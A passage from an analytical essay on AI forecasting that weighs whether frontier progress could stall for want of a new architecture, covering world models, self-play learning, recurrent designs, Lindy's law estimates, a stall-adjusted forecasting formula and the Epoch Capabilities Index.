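None of this yet competes with language models at the tasks they are used for. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* puts the median date for AMI Labs' first public release at March 2028, and gives a 21 per cent chance that a world model will beat frontier language models on a real benchmark by 2028. In October a JEPA model with 109 million parameters beat Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times its size. FutureSearch treats this as a near miss because the researchers used their own measure of success and Qwen2.5 is not a frontier model.

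Other companies build world models that do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few actions beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who runs the startup Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 15 months, but it could train on text from the internet. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that startups pay people to do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

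Transformers can also form world models on their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi routes gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Next-token prediction sometimes produces a good model of the world, though LeCun is right that it doesn't guarantee one.

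### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, worries that a model that learns by imitating people may struggle to get far beyond human ideas. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no product yet but aims to build models that learn only from their own experience. Transformer reports that he raised over $1 billion for it in April.

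The approach has worked very well in games. Silver's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

But chess came with a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of every game. A program that moves at random can learn chess because it will sometimes beat another random player, but one that acts at random in a laboratory will never cure a disease, so it would have no success to learn from. Pretraining on human text largely solves this problem because the model's first attempts are already sensible, but Silver's approach gives up that advantage.

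A better way of learning might carry over between fields. In 2025 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind let a network improve its own learning rule, using the experience of many simulated agents. The rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games that weren't used to develop it. But all these games had scores, and nobody has shown that the method works where success is hard to define.

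### Symbols, loops and lasting memory

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning are meant to fix unreliable logic. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, a symbolic program derives everything that follows from a geometry problem's starting facts. If it gets stuck, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the program tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

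The field already has the combination in this loose sense, since Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a language that a symbolic program checks. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs has a more ambitious goal, a graph of concepts that the system can revise after training, as he thinks people revise theirs. His company raised $13.5 million in March, a little over 1 per cent of what Silver raised.

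Recurrent designs reduce the computation needed for long inputs. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size summary with every token, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. A 3-billion-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, matched transformers twice its size. But a fixed-size summary has to leave things out, and recurrent models are much worse than transformers at copying long passages. Many developers now combine recurrent and attention layers in one model, which suggests that recurrence may arrive gradually.

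Google's Titans, announced at the start of 2025, adds a memory that keeps training while the model reads and changes most when the text is surprising. The models had under a billion parameters. The tests covered single long inputs, so they didn't show whether such a memory would stay useful over months of work.

Independent tests can change the explanation for an impressive result. In 2025 the startup Sapient Intelligence reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, solved 40 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The company credited a brain-inspired design with one slow and one fast part. ARC Prize measured 32 per cent on its own hidden puzzles and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in the same set-up. Most of the benefit came from letting the network refine its answer repeatedly.

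### How long earlier designs took

A new design brings two waits, one for the idea and another for its development into something that leads the field. History gives some idea of how long the development takes:

| Idea | Early key paper | Breakthrough | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 1997 | Google Translate, 2016 | 19 |
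| Diffusion models for images | 2015 | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 7 |
| Training deep networks on human preferences | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 |

The two longest waits were partly for faster chips and more data, which developers now have, and that is one reason to expect a shorter delay next time. But the table includes only successes. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a much-discussed design called capsule networks in the same year as the transformer, and it never caught on.

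Suppose researchers publish ten promising designs in one year, and one of them leads the field three years later. Historians will record a lead time of three years, but someone who had picked one of the ten at random would have had a 90 per cent chance of picking a design that didn't succeed. JEPA may or may not succeed. LeCun proposed it in 2022, so it has already taken longer than the transformer took to reach GPT-3.

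### Alexander's case for a short wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new kind of model. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance that big should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so an advance on that scale should take about 16.

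A common version of the rule puts the chance of waiting more than x years at t/(t + x). This formula reproduces Alexander's estimates of a 25 per cent chance within three years and within five. It also gives the long waits, which he leaves out:

| Size of the missing idea | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
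| As big as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

So anyone who accepts a one-in-four chance of a three-year wait on these grounds should also accept a one-in-four chance of more than 27 years. Alexander thinks the rule overstates the wait, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself will help. That may be right, but the only fact about AI that the rule uses is a date, and the result depends on which date is chosen. If the count starts from chain of thought in 2024, which is on Alexander's own list of landmarks, the next idea of that size would be due in about two years.

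His point about scale is stronger. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to repeat. Training GPT-3 took roughly 14,000 times as much computing as training the larger model in the original transformer paper, but the same calculations would take two or three hours on 100,000 modern chips. A laboratory that found a better design could therefore try it at a large scale almost at once. The design might still need new kinds of data and a new training recipe, as world models already do.

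Alexander also argues that the leading laboratories have little reason to risk a new design while the old one keeps improving. If scaling failed, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried existing proposals, and then a return to rapid progress. This assumes that one of those proposals is right. Hundreds of able researchers with enormous computers would test them quickly, but if none worked, someone would first have to think of a new one.

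Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, and that other leading companies are also looking for alternatives. Starting now, without waiting to see whether scaling fails, could shorten the wait for a new kind of model, since some of the work will be done before anyone needs it. But it also means the laboratories will have less extra effort to add later.

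### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

Others think nobody can predict when a basic discovery will happen. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Physicists' forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day of reading his remarks. In 1955 Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no fusion power station exists yet.

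Popper's argument is a good reason to give a wide range of dates. It is no reason to choose a late one.

People in the industry disagree about how much is missing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, the field was back in "the age of research again, just with big computers". In the same interview, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Hassabis estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are missing. The chance of a stall would be lower, because researchers could find those ideas while current models are still improving.

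Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also bet that someone will find a new architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling is not enough. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman only predicted that a better design exists and suggested using AI to look for it, which is compatible with reaching AGI without a new design.

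The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on the subject in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about current approaches in general, though people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of thought counted as scaling, and they weren't asked how long a replacement would take.

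The wording of a survey question can change the forecast a great deal. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Both surveys predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what experts think now.

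### Putting a stall into a forecast

A forecaster can combine all this in one line:

P = (1 − s) × p + s × q

- P is the chance of superintelligence by some date.
- s is the chance of a stall.
- p is the chance of superintelligence by that date if there is no stall.
- q is the chance if there is one.

All the inputs below are invented. Suppose the date is ten years away, a stall is as likely as not, p is 70 per cent and q is 35 per cent. Then P = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525. A coin-flip chance of a stall lowers the forecast from 70 to 52.5 per cent. Changing one input at a time gives:

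| Input | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stall, s | 20% | 63% | 80% | 42% |
| Chance without a stall, p | 50% | 42.5% | 90% | 62.5% |
| Chance despite a stall, q | 10% | 40% | 60% | 65% |

People argue mostly about s, but q matters just as much here, and it depends on the length of the wait. Suppose the chance of reaching superintelligence is about 11 per cent in each year without a stall, which adds up to 70 per cent over ten years. Suppose also that a stall starts immediately, stops all progress towards superintelligence until a new design arrives, and then lets it resume as before:

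| Length of the stall | Chance despite a stall, q | Forecast, P |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 68% | 69% |
| 3 years | 57% | 63% |
| 6.4 years | 35% | 52.5% |
| 10 years or more | 0% | 35% |

If Alexander is right that the confusion would last a few months, even a stall that was sure to happen would hardly change the forecast. But if the wait follows Lindy's law with a median of nine years, q is about 26 per cent and the forecast is 48 per cent. That may be too pessimistic, since chips, data centres and AI's other abilities would keep improving during the stall, and a new design could then catch up quickly.

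The effect of a stall also depends on the length of the forecast. With the same yearly chance, a 50 per cent risk of a 6.4-year stall cuts a three-year forecast from 30 to 15 per cent, but a thirty-year forecast only from 97 to 96 per cent. The argument about missing abilities therefore matters far more to someone planning for 2029 than to someone planning for 2056.

A forecaster who arrived at 70 per cent by checking how often predictions about AI come true has already allowed for some stalls, so lowering that figure to account for them would count the same risk twice.

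### What a combined index can hide

The best general measure of progress shows no sign of a stall. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with a trend of only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to what METR has measured.

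Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The trend predicted about 168, with a 90 per cent range from 164 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call this one data point. Individual scores can also shift. Lee gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch AI's November figure was 169.

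An index like this can keep rising even if one ability doesn't. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise as capability grows. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 220 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 would score 0.1 per cent and a model at 174 would score 1 per cent. An optimist would say that the test is hard and that models will score 50 per cent in mid-2030, when the trend reaches 220, while a critic would say that the ability isn't improving. Both explanations fit the scores, so the index can't show which is right.

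This has already happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the Pro version set a record of about 162 on the index, but the standard version scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That gap closed within months, but nobody could have predicted that from the index.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software can show a sudden jump but not a long-term difference in growth, because its method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the main index. Epoch AI found that scores on individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, with a low of 0.46, so the measured abilities mostly rise together. But abilities that have no good benchmark, such as choosing research problems, don't affect the index.

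In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Observations that should change the odds

A general stall would show up slowly, because the trend line does not reach the current record of 174 until about April 2027, and the bottom of its 90 per cent range does not reach it until about August. One disappointing release is therefore weak evidence of a stall, but it would be strong evidence if the record still stood at the end of 2027, after another year of growth in computing power.

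The odds that a single ability will stall should rise if several generations of leading models score about the same on a fair test of it with hidden questions while the index climbs by 20 points or more. The odds should fall if a model with the current design chooses a research question that experts then take up themselves, or if agents keep improving at a real job for months while copies without memory do not.

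How much an observation should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it is if a stall is coming than if one isn't. In the invented forecast used earlier, the chance of a stall was 50 per cent. An observation twice as likely before a stall as otherwise would raise that chance to 67 per cent and lower the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 52.5 to about 47 per cent.

Success for a new design would be harder to interpret. If a JEPA model beat the best language models at long-term planning, and kept its lead as both grew, critics would have good evidence that the old design lacked something, but most of the wait for a new one would be over. If a leading laboratory moved its main model to a new architecture, that would also raise the odds that scaling the old one had reached a limit, while making a long delay less likely.
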